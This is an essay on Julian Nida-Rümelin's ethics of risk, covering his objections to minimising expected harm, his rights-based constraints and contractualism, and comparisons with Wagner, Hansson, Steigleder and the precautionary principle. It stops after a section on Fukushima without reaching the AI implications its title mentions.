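# Julian Nida-Rümelin's Ethics of Risk and What It Implies for Technology and AI

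## What Nida-Rümelin means by risk, and his case against minimising the total

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might cause harm but are not certain to, such as licensing a reactor, approving a vaccine or driving through a town. Engineers, insurers and regulators often compare the options by multiplying each possible harm by its probability, adding up the results and preferring the option with the lowest total. The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin finds this method useful, but he rejects it as a complete rule for what people may do to each other. In his view, it can be wrong to impose a risk on someone even if doing so would lower the total expected harm.

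Nida-Rümelin trained in physics and philosophy and wrote his doctoral thesis on decision theory and ethics under the philosopher of science Wolfgang Stegmüller, according to *Die Realität des Risikos* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld 2021). He later worked at the University of Munich and served as a minister of state. His publication list, the *Schriftenverzeichnis* (Nida-Rümelin 2025), includes a 1993 book against consequentialism (the view that only the value of an act's consequences makes it right or wrong) and the 1996 essay "Ethik des Risikos".

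Nida-Rümelin, Schulenburg and Rath set out the theory at book length in *Risikoethik* (2012), which has four parts. The first covers concepts and types of risk situation. The second examines criteria from decision theory, along with the precautionary principle. The third covers ethical criteria. It contains a critique of consequentialism, a case for deontological constraints (limits on what anyone may do to a person, which hold even when breaking them would produce more good overall), and an attempt to combine those constraints with optimisation by allowing optimisation only within them. The fourth applies the result through contractualism, the view that rules are legitimate if reasonable people could all agree to them under fair conditions.

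### Risk as something real

In *Risikoethische und entscheidungstheoretische Aspekte des Infektionsschutzes*, a 2021 chapter on infection control, Nida-Rümelin defines a risk as a probable harm that human action can influence. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would be a danger but not a risk in this sense. The definition also keeps harm and probability separate and leaves open how they should be combined. In professional risk analysis, as Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the word often means the product of the two. Anyone who adopts that usage has already partly accepted that the option with the smaller product is better.

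He also insists that risks are real. In the 1990s a large reinsurance company published a volume whose title declared risk to be a construct, and Nida-Rümelin thinks this was the wrong message. People can observe and investigate harms, and long series of data show how often they occur. His opponent here is the Munich sociologist Ulrich Beck, author of *Risikogesellschaft* (1986). In his 2006 lecture *Rationale Risiko-Kriterien für Hochtechnologien?*, Nida-Rümelin reads Beck as holding that there can be no objective risks, and answers with a survey of American college students. Asked how many people smoking kills in the United States each year, the students guessed 2,400 on average. The figure he gives is 150,000. For alcohol they guessed 2,600, against about 100,000. For commercial aviation they guessed too high, at 650 deaths against 130. These guesses can be wrong only if there is a fact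 about how many people die from each cause.

The argument is limited, because a sociologist who shares Beck's view can accept that death counts are facts and still reply that a society chooses which harms to count and how heavily. Nida-Rümelin concedes much of this. He observes that insurers who measure harm in money rate the risk in sub-Saharan Africa as low and the risk in Tokyo as enormous, because an earthquake would destroy more expensive property in Tokyo. People also differ in how much they fear death or the loss of money. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept that where good frequency data are missing, probability estimates are partly subjective and have to meet only minimum conditions of coherence, such as the axioms of probability theory. Nida-Rümelin defends a conditional objectivity, in which the size of a risk stops being a matter of opinion once a society agrees on a measure of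 harm and has reliable data.

That is enough for his practical purpose. He argues that if all estimates were equally good, disputes about technology could only be ideological fights. It also means that he objects to the standard decision rule but not to the use of numbers.

### The rule at its strongest

Nida-Rümelin calls the rule the Bayes criterion; a plainer name is the expected-value criterion. For an option *a* with possible outcomes 1 to *n*, it reads:

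EV(*a*) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* if someone chooses *a*, and vᵢ is the value of that outcome, negative for harms. The rule is to choose the option with the highest EV. Where only deaths are at stake, this means minimising the expected number of deaths. Applied to a whole society, the rule requires adding up gains and losses across different people, which is called aggregation, so one person's gain can offset another's loss.

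Nida-Rümelin grants that minimising the expected total harm seems, at first sight, an entirely plausible way to handle risk. Hansson supplies the best argument for it. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variations largely cancel out, so about 100 more people will die each year if seat belts are optional. Minimising the expected number of deaths therefore quite reliably reduces the actual number.

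The argument no longer holds when events are rare. Hansson compares a probability of 0.001 that 50 people die with a probability of 0.1 that one person dies. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the criterion favours the first option, yet nobody can know which option will lead to fewer deaths. A defender can partly answer this by treating the choice as one of many under a common policy, so that the averaging works across the whole set. The criterion is therefore strongest as a policy for large numbers of similar, moderate harms. Most of Nida-Rümelin's objections still apply in those cases, even though the statistics are sound.

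### Five objections

Nida-Rümelin raised these objections in 1996, and Wagner reconstructs them in *Prolegomena zu einer Ethik des Risikos* (2003), a doctoral thesis on the ethics of risk. They are based on a single case. Suppose a measure would lower the total health risk of a population by exposing a few individuals to certain injury and an early death. The measure counts as an improvement if the aim is to minimise total risk, because expected deaths fall. But a court would treat it as intentional bodily harm and, depending on the circumstances, as manslaughter or murder.

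A sum of expected deaths doesn't show who decides to take a risk or who bears it. Nida-Rümelin thinks it makes a fundamental difference whether people choose to accept a risk or have it forced on them by others. Hansson makes the same objection using the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic benefits to the Swedish population outweigh the health risks, but the neighbours carry all of those risks and receive only a small share of the benefits. Comparing the totals favours the factory whether or not the neighbours agreed to the risks.

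**Sacrificing one for several.** Doctors could save four patients who urgently need organs by letting an accident victim with a hopeless prognosis die. Nida-Rümelin holds, in Wagner's account, that they may not let the victim die for this purpose, even if they know for certain that the four will otherwise die. The victim may decide to donate an organ, such as a kidney, but nobody else may make that decision. Because the outcomes are certain, the verdict does not depend on doubts about probabilities. A consequentialist might explain it by side effects, such as patients losing trust in hospitals, but the wrong would then lie in the loss of trust rather than in what the doctors did to the victim.

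Wagner argues that the example is persuasive partly because the numbers are small, and that a strict right looks less plausible as the number of people saved rises. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the right to life is absolute. But it does little to support the expected-value criterion, which already favours sacrificing one person to save four.

**Autonomy.** Nida-Rümelin's third objection is that others may not normally impose a measure on someone against that person's will, even if it would benefit the person on balance. His example in the 2006 lecture is smoking. Someone with the power to stop a smoker would perhaps be doing the smoker a favour, but stopping them would still be impermissible because adults are responsible for themselves. This also applies to people who misjudge the danger.

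Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, argued in 1969 that the risks people accept when they choose them are far higher than those they accept when others impose them, by as much as a factor of a thousand. Some risk researchers take this as a sign of gross irrationality, since a death is equally bad whatever its source. Nida-Rümelin disputes their assumption that only the size of a risk can be a reason for or against accepting it. Someone who freely takes on the high risks of firefighting can consistently refuse a small risk from a company's product, because the two cases differ in who made the decision. He adds that having a right includes being able to waive it.

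He is persuasive on the principle, but less so when he uses it to explain the whole gap between voluntary and imposed risks. Some of that gap may come from error. Drivers who believe that holding the wheel themselves makes a crash a thousand times less likely are wrong about frequencies, and his view that risk is real commits him to saying so. Starr's factor does not separate the effect of autonomy from that of false belief. Nida-Rümelin can defend the narrower claim that such a gap is not by itself evidence of irrationality.

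**Distribution.** Nida-Rümelin imagines a government that puts a very high risk on ten per cent of the population, perhaps the disadvantaged, and thereby lowers the risk to the other ninety per cent so much that the total falls. To use invented figures, suppose everyone in a population of one million faces a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000, which gives 100 expected deaths. Under a new policy, 100,000 people face a risk of 9 in 10,000 and the rest face none, which gives 90. The criterion of minimising the total favours the new policy, although it multiplies one group's risk by nine. Nida-Rümelin thinks most people would reject such a policy as unjust.

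His other example starts from a risk that looks like nothing at all. For a healthy person in middle age, he reckons, the chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 10,000. An extra risk of one in a million raises it by one per cent, no more than small changes in daily habits do. Studies of nuclear power put the added risk at about this level even for people living close to a reactor, and lightning is roughly as dangerous. Across the German population, however, the sum is:

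80,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 80 deaths a year

If officials knew which eighty people would die for the sake of some economic advantage, the law would not let them go ahead. Yet the expected-value criterion gives the same score to the certain deaths of eighty identified people as to an ex ante risk (the risk at the moment of decision) of one in a million for each of eighty million people. Nida-Rümelin concludes that the distribution of risk matters as well as the total.

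The figure of eighty is illustrative, since people far from a reactor would bear less risk than those beside it. A reader could conclude from the comparison that the spread-out risk is acceptable, because it burdens no one more than lightning does, or that it is as bad as killing eighty people and only harder to see. Hansson points out that societies spend far more to rescue identified victims than to prevent statistical deaths, and that this is not easy to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same. Nida-Rümelin would have regulators ask who benefits, who is harmed, and whether the risk to any individual crosses a threshold beyond which nobody should have to bear it. Those questions are sensible, but the example still leaves open how much eighty anonymous deaths should weigh once every individual risk is below the threshold.

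**One scale for lives and money.** To compute an expected value, someone has to put every outcome on a single scale. Suppose people's preferences show that they price their own death at 4 million marks. Nida-Rümelin, as Wagner reports, then imagines a game of Russian roulette that pays 4 million marks with a probability of 90% and kills the player with a probability of 10%:

EV = 0.9 × 4,000,000 − 0.1 × 4,000,000 = +3,200,000 marks

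Declining to play has a value of zero, so the criterion requires playing. At this price, it would require playing at any risk of death below 50%.

An economist can reply that people's choices about tiny risks reveal a price for their lives only at that level of risk. Someone who accepts 4 marks for an extra one-in-a-million chance of death need not accept the same rate for a 10% chance. If they refuse the game, they show that avoiding death is worth more than 36 million marks to them at the higher risk. A utility function in which each additional million adds less utility can represent both choices consistently. The example therefore refutes a fixed exchange rate between money and death, but not more refined versions of the criterion.

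The second half of the argument is harder to rebut. Nida-Rümelin says that on a purely consequentialist view it does not matter who receives the winnings, so playing could be a duty even when one person risks death and another receives the money. Raising the price of a life does not avoid this result, because for any finite price some sum of benefits to others exceeds it. If the price were infinite, the smallest chance of a death would outweigh every ordinary good, and nobody would be permitted to drive to work. He takes this dilemma as a reason to protect life by a constraint instead of looking for the right price.

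Wagner objects that the contrast between lives and money is too sharp. Drawing on the philosopher Konrad Ott, he notes that economic success also pays for pensions and health care and helps keep the social peace, so weighing risk against profit can mean weighing one moral good against another. This is often true of public budgets, and it weakens any suggestion that economic reasons have no moral weight, but it does not show that one person must die to fund another's pension.

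### The utilitarian reply

A consequentialist can use rules other than maximising expected value. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher who was also the first examiner of Wagner's thesis, holds that utilitarians must maximise expected value for acts that people repeat often, but not for single or occasional acts with grave but very improbable consequences. Wagner uses this point against Kristin Shrader-Frechette, another critic of utilitarianism, but it also bears on Nida-Rümelin's argument.

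This fits what Hansson says about rare events, and it shows that utilitarianism and the Bayes criterion are not the same doctrine. But it does little to answer the five objections. The transplant case involves a known death and four known rescues, not an improbable catastrophe. The roulette player's 10% chance of dying is hardly remote. Eighty deaths a year from a technology in routine operation are repeated harms, for which Birnbacher's utilitarian still maximises expected utility, since the exemption covers only improbable catastrophes such as a reactor meltdown.

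Utilitarians have more to say about distribution. Wagner points out that they give equal consideration to everyone's interests and would accept a heavier risk for a minority only under strong restrictions, after weighing the benefits, the possible harm and people's attitudes to risk. A government that reasoned this way would often refuse to put the risk on the ten per cent, but its refusal would depend on the weight it gave each consideration, and with other weights it would agree.

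The two sides differ in the same way over consent. The consequentialist whom Wagner describes gives moral weight to the fact that a risk is involuntary, but treats it as one consideration among others. Nida-Rümelin allows people to minimise expected harm only if dignity, life, rights and justice remain intact. Better probability estimates will not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same estimates.

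## Rights, consent and the social contract as limits on imposed risk

Nida-Rümelin offers a procedure as an alternative to minimising total expected harm. Anyone who proposes a risky measure must first ask whose rights it would endanger. If it would endanger no one's rights, they may choose the best option by comparing probabilities and harms. If it would endanger someone's rights, they need that person's consent, or a collective decision that the person has reason to accept. The expected-value criterion applies only to options that have passed these checks.

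### Five circles of rights

The fullest statement of the order is in the 1996 essay, a revised version of a talk in Stuttgart, which Wagner quotes at length. Nida-Rümelin pictures rights as concentric circles. From the centre outwards they are:

1. the right to life, which includes protection against inhuman living conditions and, more doubtfully, a collective right to life
2. human rights that go beyond survival, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of religion and the freedom to shape one's own life
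3. civil rights, such as political participation and individual social rights
4. the rights of non-human beings, above all the right of sentient animals not to be tormented
5. property rights, which he considers weak

An inner circle of rights takes priority over an outer one, and nobody may trade one off against the other. More religious freedom for many people cannot make up for violating one person's right to life. Murder remains impermissible whatever good it does, except possibly in extreme cases such as killing a tyrant. Even the weak right to property may not be violated merely to increase the total benefit.

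Suppose a council has to choose one of three sites for a waste incinerator. Site A has the lowest expected harm overall, but its fumes would certainly shorten the lives of a few people next door. The expected-value criterion selects A. Under Nida-Rümelin's procedure, the council rules out A before comparing expected harms, then picks whichever of B and C has the lower expected harm. This optimisation within constraints works well as long as B and C violate nobody's rights, but in practice they would also put someone at a small risk of death.

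### Consent and the veto

Nida-Rümelin holds that if I tell someone I will accept a higher probability of death in return for certain advantages, that person may impose that risk on me. Without such consent, nobody may in principle restrict my right to life, my human rights or my civil rights.

Taken strictly, this rule forbids almost everything, because every power line and delivery van slightly raises the probability of death for someone who never agreed to it. Nida-Rümelin concedes the point in his 2006 lecture. Asking every individual would end all technological development, and economic and social development with it, since somebody would always refuse. A little arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Suppose 10,000 people live near the incinerator and each of them, independently, is 99.9% likely to agree. The probability that all of them agree is:

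0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

That is about 1 in 22,000, in a town where hardly anyone objects.

Some technologies avoid the problem because the people affected, unlike the incinerator's neighbours, can each decide whether to accept them. Nida-Rümelin's example is genetically modified maize, which shoppers can choose not to buy as long as it is labelled.

### A contract about how to decide

In his chapter on infection control, Nida-Rümelin calls this situation an aporia, a dead end in the argument, and says that political philosophy has already resolved a similar one. Since Thomas Hobbes, modern thinkers have held that nobody is by nature subject to anyone else. Yet governments coerce and imprison people. Contractualists explain this by saying that reasonable people could agree to a government under certain conditions, such as a guarantee of individual rights, because it serves each person's interest.

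Nida-Rümelin applies the same reasoning to risk. People who disagree about an incinerator may still agree on a procedure for settling the matter. If the procedure respects individual rights and belongs to a just set of institutions, its result counts as a form of consensus, even for those who lost. In the 2006 lecture he speaks of a second social contract, in addition to the one that supports political institutions, that supports a society's collective decisions, including those about technology.

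Drawing on the 1996 text, Wagner sets out several conditions the procedure must meet. Limiting harm comes first, so decision-makers must do everything they can to avoid violating individual rights, such as the right to health. In a developed society without extreme scarcity, basic goods take priority and the worse off deserve special consideration. A simple majority is not enough without safeguards for individual rights.

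Markets may also redistribute risk, since people can agree to run higher risks or to weaken their own rights. They may do so only if they start from fair conditions and their agreement burdens nobody else. For example, a well-paid diver with other job offers can accept dangerous work, but a factory owner and a customer cannot agree to endanger the people downstream.

This solution is weakest in its use of the word "consent". A neighbour who votes against the incinerator and loses has not waived anything. At most the neighbour has accepted the procedure, and someone could refuse that too, which would give each person a veto over the procedure instead of the incinerator. Nida-Rümelin avoids this by asking what reasonable people could agree to. But his consent rule for individuals had no such test, and a person's decision counted whether or not the reasoning behind it was rational. Collective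 consent is therefore different from a waiver and weaker than one, and it needs its own justification.

Nida-Rümelin wrote in 2021 that a society has to discuss its risks openly and seek the widest consensus it can get, though it will never reach a complete one. Asserting that reasonable people would agree isn't enough. For this reason he criticised leading politicians who, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, presented their measures as following from virology. Virologists can estimate the effects of closing schools, but they cannot take responsibility for the decision.

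He also admits that collective procedures can work badly. He wrote in 2006 that they are usually path-dependent, so the order in which a body votes on the options can determine which one wins, and this invites strategic behaviour. He found Germany's National Ethics Council divided into a majority and a minority camp that kept repeating the same arguments. Wagner, discussing the proceduralist Kristin Shrader-Frechette, doubts that a decision becomes acceptable because of how it was made, and adds that not everyone affected can take part. The objection has less force against Nida-Rümelin, whose conditions also limit what a procedure may decide, but it still counts against any claim that the result has everyone's consent.

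### Coherence and the pandemic

A fair procedure could produce a strict rule for one danger and a lax rule for another that is just as great, so Nida-Rümelin also requires rules to be coherent. Lawyers call a measure proportionate if its benefits justify its burden. Nida-Rümelin wants it also to fit the way the society treats other risks. Societies commonly settle hard cases by setting a threshold below which a risk counts as acceptable. German officials did this in the 1970s with the one-in-a-million risk to people living near a reactor. Without asking whether that calculation was right, he argues that anyone who accepts such a threshold for reactors has to explain why a much smaller risk of infection justifies heavy restrictions.

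Nida-Rümelin distinguishes the criteria from the measures they justify. The criteria must be clear, have a basis in law and agree with those the society uses elsewhere. The measures can differ between regions and groups, because the danger differs. Some measures are never permissible, however many people would benefit. For example, a government may not force people into trials to speed up a vaccine's approval, because using people as mere instruments violates human dignity.

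Requiring coherence can expose a double standard, but it does not determine which policy should change. If a country tolerates thousands of influenza deaths a year and then closes its schools to prevent a similar number of deaths from a new virus, it could restore coherence by opening the schools or by doing far more about influenza. Existing practice may also reflect habit or industry influence. The requirement is therefore more useful for demanding reasons than for calculating the right level of protection.

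The pandemic also raised the question of whether life comes before everything else. In spring 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the German parliament, denied that the constitutional right to life and physical integrity outranks every right except human dignity. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas disagreed, but Nida-Rümelin thinks each was right about a different question. He agrees with Habermas that nobody may kill some people to save a larger number. The Federal Constitutional Court took this view when it ruled on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. In general policy, however, he agrees with Schäuble that protecting health does not outrank everything else, since otherwise a society would have to shut down all its activities.

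This distinction is more useful than the circles because it separates the deliberate sacrifice of a person, which no benefit can justify, from a general practice that leaves everyone with some risk, which a society may weigh against freedom, education or work. But many policies lie between the two. A rule that saves thousands of people and predictably exposes a few care-home residents to a high risk does not deliberately sacrifice anyone, but it concentrates the danger on people whom officials could almost name. For such cases, Nida-Rümelin has to fall back on justice and on limits to what any individual should bear.

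### Wagner's objections

Wagner criticizes the foundations of Nida-Rümelin's theory as well as its results. Nida-Rümelin wants ethics to start from concrete cases in which moral judgements have proved very reliable and command wide agreement, and to work those judgements into a coherent set of rules, rather than derive verdicts from axioms. Wagner calls this circular, because identifying the reliable judgements already requires a standard of moral correctness, which the theory was supposed to provide. Wide agreement doesn't solve the problem, because other societies may agree on something else.

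A coherentist can reply that every ethical theory has to start from some judgements, and that these remain open to revision. Axioms are no better, since people also judge them by what follows from them. This reply removes the suspicion of a simple fallacy, but it does not show that only one result is coherent. Wagner's criticism of the ranking is stronger on this point. The ranking puts civil rights before the rights of animals. Nida-Rümelin says that this order matches the natural weighting of everyday moral judgements, but that would not make it right, and on animals he appeals openly to his own intuition. Wagner agrees that most people in his society would accept the order, but he points out that some would rank animals higher and others would leave them out.

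The ranking also fits poorly with the consent rule. Nida-Rümelin says that consent matters chiefly for the three inner circles, yet all five are supposed to restrict optimisation, which Wagner sees as a contradiction. One could answer that the fourth circle needs a different rule because animals cannot consent, but Nida-Rümelin does not supply one. He also concedes that a fully developed theory might need more complex weighing than a simple ranking. Wagner thinks this concession threatens the whole strict structure.

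Wagner's strongest objections to the strict rule are his practical cases. Someone with mild influenza raises the probability of death for everyone nearby, and under the strict rule would need their permission before getting on a bus. Influenza kills several thousand people a year, and Wagner grants that people may be too careless about it, but they would still ask for better protection, not general quarantine. Air traffic endangers people on the ground, some of whom have never flown or have openly objected to it, yet most people accept it because safety standards are high. No state can spend unlimited money on preventing road deaths, so at some point it has to weigh lives against resources. Wagner concludes that people do weigh the right to life, and that a coherent theory built on these judgements would have to allow it.

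These cases refute a rule that requires each person's consent to every exposure. Nida-Rümelin had already given up that rule for collective risks in 1996, and a contract about general practices can permit buses and aircraft without asking each passer-by. But whoever drafts the contract must decide how much danger is too much, which means weighing a small chance of death against freedom of movement. When the dispute is about how much risk a right allows, we cannot secure all rights first and optimise afterwards.

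Wagner acknowledges that he is criticising a short talk. The 2012 book by Nida-Rümelin and colleagues addresses several of his points. Chapters 8 and 9 cover the constraints and their coherentist integration with optimisation, a relation Wagner had found unclear. Chapters 10 to 12 apply contractualism to the practice of risk. Influenza and air traffic are best dealt with there, because the contract applies to practices, not single encounters. The circularity objection is harder to answer this way. Wagner also asks why coherence should be an ethical standard at all, and a coherentist integration assumes that it is.

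None of these five chapters is about the ranking of the circles, and Nida-Rümelin treats it less strictly in his other writings. In 2006 he endorses the view that human dignity is absolute under the German constitution, whereas life can be weighed in extreme cases. In 2021 he names dignity, life, rights, justice, shared social practice and social cohesion as limits, without ranking the rights. Wagner was therefore right about the strict ranking. His criticism does not refute the ban on sacrificing people, because neither the influenza case nor the air traffic case requires anyone to pick out a victim.

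### Steigleder's two kinds of risk

The Bochum philosopher Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also starts from rights and wants to avoid banning ordinary activities. He first explains why a mere possibility of harm can infringe a right. In his example, Smith finds a pistol on a table, does not know whether it is loaded, points it at Jones and pulls the trigger, but the pistol is empty. Jones was never in danger, but Smith still acted wrongly, because his act must be judged by what a reasonable person had to assume beforehand. Steigleder infers that people wrong someone when they put that person at risk of significant harm and lack a good enough reason for doing so. Everyone also has a right, within limits, to act in ways that impose risks, he argues, because a general ban would restrict everyone's actions too much.

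He then divides risks into two kinds. People may generally impose risks to freedom, or F-risks, because a ban would restrict people's freedom disproportionately. F-risks include risks of moderate, temporary harm and of damage that the agent can almost fully compensate for. Someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if they can afford a new copy, but not over a signed first edition. People with a bad cold should keep their distance and avoid sneezing at others, but they need not isolate themselves in all circumstances. F-risks also include grave dangers to single individuals that the agent can control, such as the danger a careful driver poses to pedestrians. All other risks are risks to well-being, or W-risks, which nobody may impose without a special justification.

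This handles the common cold better than the consent rule does, because nobody has to ask permission. Wagner's influenza case remains difficult, because Steigleder explicitly limits his example to colds less serious than influenza. Driving is also less settled than he suggests. Each careful driver can be nearly certain of not killing anyone, but across millions of journeys some careful drivers will. Steigleder notes that many drivers do not take the care that makes the risk permissible, and he calls for regulation. A regulator has to consider all driving together, and can predict that some people will be killed.

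He accepts three justifications for W-risks. The first is the informed and voluntary consent of the people affected. The second is that a more basic right takes priority in a given situation, as when someone damages property to save a life. The third is that the risk is what he calls normatively inevitable, meaning it belongs to a practice that prevents greater risks or protects everyone's rights better overall. Criminal courts, for example, sometimes convict the innocent, but people would be less secure without them. Steigleder attaches conditions to this third justification. Each person affected must be better protected with the practice than without it, society must help those who are harmed, and those who benefit most should contribute most to that help. He allows unequal risks where a more equal distribution would leave everyone worse off, provided that people in the disadvantaged group,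 or at least their descendants, generally have a chance to leave it.

### Hansson's fair exchange

Sven Ove Hansson, whose factory example served as an objection to the expected-value criterion, also begins with a right not to face risks from others. An equitable social system of risk-taking can override this right, but only if it works to the advantage of the person at risk. The neighbours of the Swedish factory would have to accept its fumes only if they themselves gained from such a system. A benefit to the Swedish population as a whole would not be enough.

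Steigleder doubts that an exchange of risks can justify driving. If the exchange means that drivers impose the same risk on each other, it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who never drive. If it means that all the different risks people impose on one another add up to the same potential for harm, it is hard to tell whether they do. This second difficulty is real, but it also applies to Steigleder's own test. Showing that a practice protects each person's rights better overall requires comparing that person's risks and benefits with what they would have been otherwise.

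The three theories differ most over a person who lives under a flight path, never flies and objects to aircraft. Nida-Rümelin holds that the objector has to accept the risk if a fair procedure that protects individual rights has approved it. Hansson would ask whether the system that includes air traffic benefits this person, perhaps through medicines that arrive by air. On Steigleder's criteria, an aircraft falling on a town is a W-risk because it could kill a great many people. Air traffic is therefore permissible only if it leaves this person's rights better protected than a ban would.

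Nida-Rümelin gives the clearest answer to who may decide, which Hansson and Steigleder leave largely open. But they give an objector who loses the vote something to appeal to, because the majority must show what that person gains. Nida-Rümelin's conditions protect the objector's rights and give special consideration to the worse off, but they do not clearly require that everyone who bears a risk benefit from it. He could add that requirement without giving up the contract, since a reasonable person would hardly agree to a system of risks that offered them nothing.

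## Precaution and catastrophic risk

A council choosing a site for an incinerator can consult long records of illness and accidents, but nobody has such records for a meltdown in a new type of reactor or the release of a new organism. Nida-Rümelin considers how much danger each person would face and whether that person could reasonably be asked to bear it, so he needs a way to make decisions even when estimates of that danger are poor.

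The sociologist Renn (2007), in *Risiko*, explains why estimates for very rare events are hard to check against experience. Suppose one model predicts a meltdown every 10,000 reactor-years and another predicts one every million. Twenty reactors running for thirty years would have about a 94% chance of no meltdown on the first model and a 99.94% chance on the second, so a record without meltdowns would barely help in choosing between them. Analysts therefore rely on simulations, which Renn considers better than intuition, although the assumptions behind them can be only partly tested.

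*Ethische Risikobewertung* (Bachmann and Rippe 2008), a study of genetically modified organisms for the Swiss environment office, argues that people who have to act can usually make at least a rough estimate of the probabilities. If they have nothing to go on, they can treat every outcome as equally likely, but the result then depends on how they divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "leak" and "no leak", the chance of a leak is 50%. Splitting "leak" into "small leak" and "large leak" raises it to 67%. Nida-Rümelin requires subjective estimates to be coherent, which rules out contradictions but still allows one person to put the same risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100 million.

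### Maximin and the flight to Munich

Maximin avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Ethik des Risikos*, Rath (2008), who co-authored *Risikoethik* four years later, derives the rule from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their talents, class or even generation. Because they have no basis for estimating their chances, they compare only the consequences and exclude any arrangement that could leave them in an unacceptable position.

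The economist John Harsanyi objected with an example about two jobs, which works equally well in a German setting. Someone in Berlin can take a dull, badly paid job there or a good one in Munich, but has to fly to Munich to get it. Let the dull job be worth 10, the good job 100 and death −1,000,000, and let the chance of a fatal crash be 1 in 10 million:

EV(Berlin) = 10

EV(Munich) = 0.9999999 × 100 − 0.0000001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 99.9

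The expected-value criterion favours Munich by a wide margin. Maximin compares 10 with −1,000,000 and favours Berlin, and it would do so even if the chance of a crash were one in a trillion. The preference for Berlin assumes that staying there carries no risk of death. If a bus could kill the person in Berlin, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin does not favour either option.

Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who defends maximin for some public decisions, replies that the example concerns a risk people choose for themselves. Rath quotes her distinction between individual risks, which people take voluntarily, and societal risks, which others typically impose on them. Nida-Rümelin's view of autonomy supports this distinction, but the objection to maximin also applies to imposed risks. Opening the air route, for example, would slightly endanger people on the ground who never fly, and maximin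 would require an authority to forbid it however safe the aircraft were.

Nida-Rümelin does not adopt maximin either. According to Wagner, his criticism of consequentialist criteria also covers minimax, which is maximin stated in terms of losses, and the Hurwicz criterion. The latter scores an option by its best and worst outcomes:

H = α × best + (1 − α) × worst

The number α, between 0 and 1, represents the decision-maker's optimism. Neither rule depends on who makes the decision or whose rights are at stake. If a government could prevent a disaster that might kill 100 people by killing one person, maximin applied to total deaths would favour the killing. Rawls's version is closer to Nida-Rümelin's view because it compares the positions of individuals, and in Rath's reading it gives the worst-off a veto over inequalities that do not benefit them.

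### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before scientists have established its probability. Rath treats it as a multi-stage process that combines utilitarian ideas with an ethics of responsibility. It applies where the science is uncertain and a possible consequence is unacceptable, and it leads to a provisional strategy of avoidance, which regulators can relax when they learn more.

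The German philosopher Hans Jonas defended a stricter kind of caution. He thought that people recognise evil more easily than good, and that they should give up progress if it carries unacceptable risks. He counted only real possibilities, but held that once an unacceptable outcome is possible, its probability no longer matters. Wagner replies that doing nothing can also be risky and needs a justification too. If a new crop might damage an ecosystem and banning it might cause a famine, Jonas's rule would require a government to avoid both the crop and the ban, which is impossible.

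Bachmann and Rippe reject the expected-value criterion, maximin and consent as general rules. In their view, people who expose others to a risk owe them a duty of care, which regulators should turn into numerical limits. Exposure below the limit is permissible and exposure above it is not, whatever the benefits. A risk of death counts as small only if its probability is extremely low. These limits resemble the thresholds Nida-Rümelin accepts, but Bachmann and Rippe insist that a theory cannot coherently be both consequentialist and deontological. This claim is too strong, since "choose the best option that violates nobody's rights" combines the two consistently. Applying their limits also requires a probability to compare with the threshold, which regulators lack when they turn to precaution.

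In *Risikoethik*, Nida-Rümelin and colleagues discuss other criteria for decisions under uncertainty in chapter 5 and the precautionary principle in chapter 6, both before the part on ethical criteria. This order suggests that they regard precaution as a rule of rational choice that still needs ethical limits. That reading fits his other work. Precautionary measures can themselves violate rights, as forced participation in vaccine trials would.

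### Euphoria and apocalypse

In his 2006 lecture, Nida-Rümelin describes a pattern he observed in the debates over nuclear energy and genetic engineering. At first, euphoric supporters almost always dominate. Around 1960, some advocates of genetic research promised that humanity would soon be able to practise eugenics, and supporters of nuclear power promised to solve the world's energy problems for good. These exaggerated claims provoked a reaction from people who believed civilian nuclear power would soon destroy the world.

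He found both camps in the nuclear power debate about equally irrational. In the 1970s, supporters warned that the lights would go out without nuclear power, which he calls nonsense. When it became clear that conventional reactors would soon use up the uranium if they met much of the world's demand, supporters turned to the fast breeder, which extracts at least 94 times as much from the fuel. But that meant an economy based on plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, and a danger that nuclear weapons would spread. At that point the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker revised his earlier enthusiasm.

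In a 2001 newspaper article on therapeutic cloning, Nida-Rümelin opposed a categorical ban but advised Germany not to follow Britain in permitting it straight away. The newspaper advertised the article with a headline asking why people should not be cloned, and politicians called for his resignation. In the lecture he also complains that demands for state guarantees of safety tempt German politicians into overly restrictive laws. He considers himself in a sense part of the environmental movement, but he objects when its caution becomes opposition to change as such.

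Nida-Rümelin finds bad arguments both for and against the breeder reactor, but this doesn't show that the danger lies halfway between what the two camps claim. The danger depends partly on physical facts, such as the half-life of plutonium, which the arguments don't affect.

In his preface to his 2021 book with Weidenfeld, Nida-Rümelin describes how economic and technological optimism displaced worries and visions of apocalypse after the Cold War, until climate change, the financial crisis and Covid-19 brought them back. The book appeared before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An interview on the Parmenides Foundation's *Die Vision für nach dem Krieg fehlt* page introduces him as a co-signatory of the journalist Alice Schwarzer's 2022 open letter, which urged the German chancellor not to send heavy weapons to Ukraine and warned of nuclear escalation. His signature shows that he took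 the danger seriously, but it is not an argument from his risk ethics. Such an argument would have to consider the rights both of people whom a nuclear war would kill and of Ukrainians left with less protection.

### What Fukushima changed

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the German government decided to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. The philosopher Sabine Döring and the economist Fritz Feger pointed out in the magazine Gehirn und Geist that the accident had made the possibility of another meltdown more vivid without raising its statistical probability. They argued that opponents and supporters of nuclear power could agree on the figures and still disagree about whether the size of the harm outweighs its improbability, so fear of a meltdown was not simply irrational.

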